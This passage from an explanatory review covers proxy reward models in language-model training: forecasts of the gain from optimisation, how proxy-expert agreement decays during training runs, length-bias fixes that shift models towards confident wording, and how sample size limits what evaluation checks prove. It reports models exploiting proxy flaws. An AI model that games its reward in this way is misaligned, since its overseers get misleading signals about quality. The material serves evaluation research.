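The same mathematics gives a more practical test. The target reward's average after ideal training equals its average over the original model's outputs, weighted by e^(proxy/λ), so an evaluator with trusted labels on those outputs can estimate it without training anything. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, these estimates usually settled within 1,000 outputs per prompt, but the experiments used a reward model's scores, which are much cheaper than expert labels. Weaker penalties require more outputs, because a few with high proxy scores then get most of the weight. The researchers also found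 that common training methods fall well short of the ideal result.

### Forecasting the gain from optimisation

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, apply this kind of weighting to items that several people have rated. They measure its strength by d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the weights are equal and grows as they concentrate on high-scoring items. For small d, the gain in human rating is approximately

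A√d + Bd.

The first term is the product of the correlation between proxy and rating, the standard deviation of the ratings, and √(2d). B depends on how good the items with extreme proxy scores are. Two proxies with the same correlation can have different values of B, so their gains diverge as selection gets stronger.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B on 30% of the items and tested the forecast on the rest. For news summaries from SummEval, they used one person's ratings as the proxy for the other raters' average. The gain at d = 0.10 averaged 0.215 rating points, and the forecast was off by 0.017 on average, compared with 0.031 when they used A alone. When they used GPT-4o's scores as the proxy instead, the gain averaged 0.068 and the forecast was off by 0.012.

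These forecasts are good only for very gentle selection. Keeping the better of two answers already corresponds to a d of about 0.19, and keeping the best of 20 to about 2.05. Choi and colleagues examined 2,101 such cases, and only four fell within the range they had checked.

Three actual training runs used a model of three billion parameters, with a second reward model in place of human ratings. The gain averaged 0.021, about half of what ideal weighting would have achieved at the same d. The forecast's average error was 0.017, only slightly better than the 0.021 from predicting no gain.

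### Agreement during training

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tracked a proxy and its target through full training runs. In one experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories. The proxy was Qwen3-8B itself acting as a judge, and the target was a score out of 100 from the much stronger Claude Opus 4.1, which stood in for a human expert. In the other experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the stand-in expert.

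Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the unaided proxy also raised the expert's scores at first, but they began to fall within a few hundred steps. At their peak, they had risen by only about 3 points for stories and 7 for plans, which is 8% and 39% of the gains from training on the expert's scores directly.

Ye and Benton measured agreement by correlating proxy and expert scores across answers to the same prompt. Under simplifying assumptions, a positive correlation means that the next small training step will raise the expert's score. But each step also changes the answers, and the correlation fell as training went on, faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. In some later rounds, the expert's score was already dropping while the correlation was still positive, so even an up-to-date positive correlation did not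 guarantee improvement.

Retraining the proxy helped, but how long the benefit lasted depended on what the proxy had learned from. When Ye and Benton repeatedly retrained the story proxy on the expert's full written assessments, it eventually delivered the whole gain with a third of the expert labels that direct training used. A version that learned only from the expert's numerical scores agreed well with the expert right after each retraining, but went wrong again within 200 steps. Both versions would have passed a check done right after retraining.

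Ye and Benton needed around 1,000 expert labels to measure the correlation cleanly, but used only 100 to see whether the expert's average score had fallen. For a developer who mainly needs to know when to stop, checking the target directly takes fewer labels than checking the proxy's fit. The study has only one or two runs per method, and its expert is a language model, so the percentages may not carry over to human experts.

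### Bias fixes that look successful

Developers often correct a known flaw in the proxy, for example by subtracting a length term from the score of a judge that prefers long answers. The link between score and length then disappears on test data. The fix may have worked, but it may also have removed a reward for useful detail, or a model later trained on the corrected score may exploit another flaw, such as a preference for confident wording.

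Lamparth and colleagues prove that different outcomes of a fix can be impossible to tell apart on the test data, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every output in it. They construct four cases in which the outputs' features, their scores before and after the fix, and their true rewards have exactly the same joint distribution. The cases differ only in the model that the developer starts training from. In the first, the fix succeeds. In the second, it succeeds but also shifts the model towards another flaw. In the third, it causes that shift without any improvement. In the fourth, it goes too far and lowers the true reward.

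The starting model could matter. If its answers vary in quality but are all equally confident, training on the corrected score can only favour better answers. The same score favours confident answers when the model's answers vary in confidence but hardly in quality. Evaluators cannot tell which case applies from test answers that came from another source.

The theorem shows that no score computed from test data can always separate the outcomes. It doesn't show how often a score would confuse them, and its four cases come from a simplified mathematical model. An evaluator also usually knows which model the developer will train, information that the test data in the theorem lack.

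Lamparth and colleagues also prove that labelled outputs from models trained before and after the fix are enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is nearly true by definition, because they define the outcomes by how the true reward and the other features change between those two models. In practice, the result is useful as a list of what to measure, which includes at least length, confidence and flattery. Even after measuring these, the developer can only rule out a shift towards the features on the list.

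In their own experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on a public reward model with three levels of length penalty and four runs at each level.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so someone who tested only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the penalty redirected training towards confidence. The penalty clearly did harm, but the rise in confidence is small compared with the loss of 15 percentage points in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less space to work out the facts.

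They then re-examined two published corrections for length by having five reward models pick the best of several answers. One correction cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts. Within individual prompts, however, three of the five reward models ended up with a bias toward short answers that was stronger than their original length bias. Pooling the prompts hid this, just as a pooled R² can hide a proxy's failure to compare models on the same input. None of 30 published works on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that the correction had worked cleanly.

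### Refuting a proxy and placing labels

A failed check is much more conclusive than a passed one, because a few trusted labels can show that a proxy has serious errors, but no sample can rule them out. If the labels are sound and the failure is too large to be due to chance, the evaluator can reject the proxy for that target and that group of outputs without knowing what caused the failure.

The checks also show where further labels would be most useful. In the example with worthless answers, labelling 100 answers at random would miss all the worthless ones 37% of the time. Labelling the ten highest-scoring of 1,000 answers would expose the problem, because the worthless answers score highest. The evaluator still needs a separate random sample to estimate the proxy's average error.

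Carefully choosing which answers to label is less useful for repairing a proxy. Ye and Benton compared randomly chosen answers with answers on which the proxy was inconsistent or disagreed most with the expert. None of these selection methods produced a better grading prompt than the others.

The learning curves from Jin and Syrgkanis can also help an evaluator decide whether to collect more randomised labels or find better auxiliary features. If extra labels sharply reduce the regret of the proxies that rely on them, the evaluator should collect more. If regret stays flat and the auxiliary features predict the target poorly, better features would probably help more.

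A well-designed test can also predict, though not guarantee, how a proxy will behave under optimisation. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tested 14 reward models on school mathematics, where the target is whether the answer is correct. For each model, they measured how far its scores diverged from true accuracy as it picked the best answer from larger and larger sets, up to 1,024 answers. They then checked how well 16 test designs that need less computation predicted this divergence.

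| Test design | Share of the variation in divergence explained |
|---|---|
| one human-written solution against one wrong answer from an early version of GPT-4 | 3% |
| one solution rewritten by GPT-4o against one wrong answer from a random model | 82% |
| three correct against three wrong answers, all from random models | 94% |

The figures are for answers from one model, MetaMATH-Mistral-7B. The mathematics part of RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses the weakest design. Its human-written solutions are much shorter than its wrong answers, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. The 94% is probably somewhat optimistic, because there were only 14 reward models and 16 designs to choose from. Also, the designs that best predicted divergence were not the best at predicting the results of reinforcement learning. Still, the difference between 3% and 94% is too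 large to be luck, and it suggests that evaluators should test proxies on varied answers that don't differ in superficial ways.

### From a check to a guarantee

Each check becomes a guarantee only with additional assumptions or data.

| Check | What a pass shows | What would make it a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out fit | small average error on similar outputs | a confidence limit on the within-input error, a fixed list of models and an unchanged mix of inputs |
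| Reward sweep | good choices at the tested settings | a proxy that stays fixed and a target that changes linearly between settings |
| Transport test | no bias large enough for the sample to reveal | a confidence interval that lies entirely within the acceptable bias |
| Trial-level check | past changes in the proxy predicted past changes in the target | future changes of the same kind, with random audits to confirm it |
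| Bias fix | no trace of the bias in test data | trusted labels on outputs from the model trained with the fix |

A reward sweep can limit regret between the settings it tests if the proxy stays fixed and the target is a linear function of the weight being varied. A fixed proxy makes the same choices at every setting, and the regret of those choices is a convex function of the weight, so regret between two tested settings can't be higher than at the worse of the two. The coding benchmark's target is linear in the fix-success and weakest-link weights together, so testing a fixed proxy at the four corners of the grid would limit its regret everywhere inside. This doesn't apply to the published results, because Jin and Syrgkanis refit the proxies at every setting. It also wouldn't work for the sharpened summarisation target, because that target isn't linear in its settings.

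How much a passed transport test proves depends mostly on sample size. With 200 labels, a mean residual of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% interval runs from about −0.045 to 0.025. The model passes, but a bias of −0.04 is still possible. The evaluator would need about 600 labels to rule out a bias larger than 0.03 in either direction, assuming the mean stays at −0.01.

Even that interval relies on the average following a bell curve, which is only approximately true. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't need this assumption, only independent labels and residuals between −1 and 1. But it takes about 8,200 labels to put the measured mean within 0.03 of the true one with 95% confidence, compared with about 270 under the bell curve. Few evaluators would pay for the extra labels, so in practice most guarantees of this kind are approximate.

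More data of the same sort can't confirm the identification theorem's assumptions, so they need another kind of support. The evaluator can ensure random assignment by design and check that replayed outputs have similar frequencies to live ones. It is harder to establish whether people react the same way inside and outside an experiment.

When deciding whether to replace the current model with the one chosen using the proxy, the evaluator can also test that decision directly by labelling both models' outputs on a fresh random sample of inputs and comparing the averages. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, about 385 pairs are enough to estimate the true gain to within 0.03 with 95% confidence, regardless of how good the proxy is. This result holds for the inputs people send now. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial,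 which would also pick up changes in what users ask once they have the new model.
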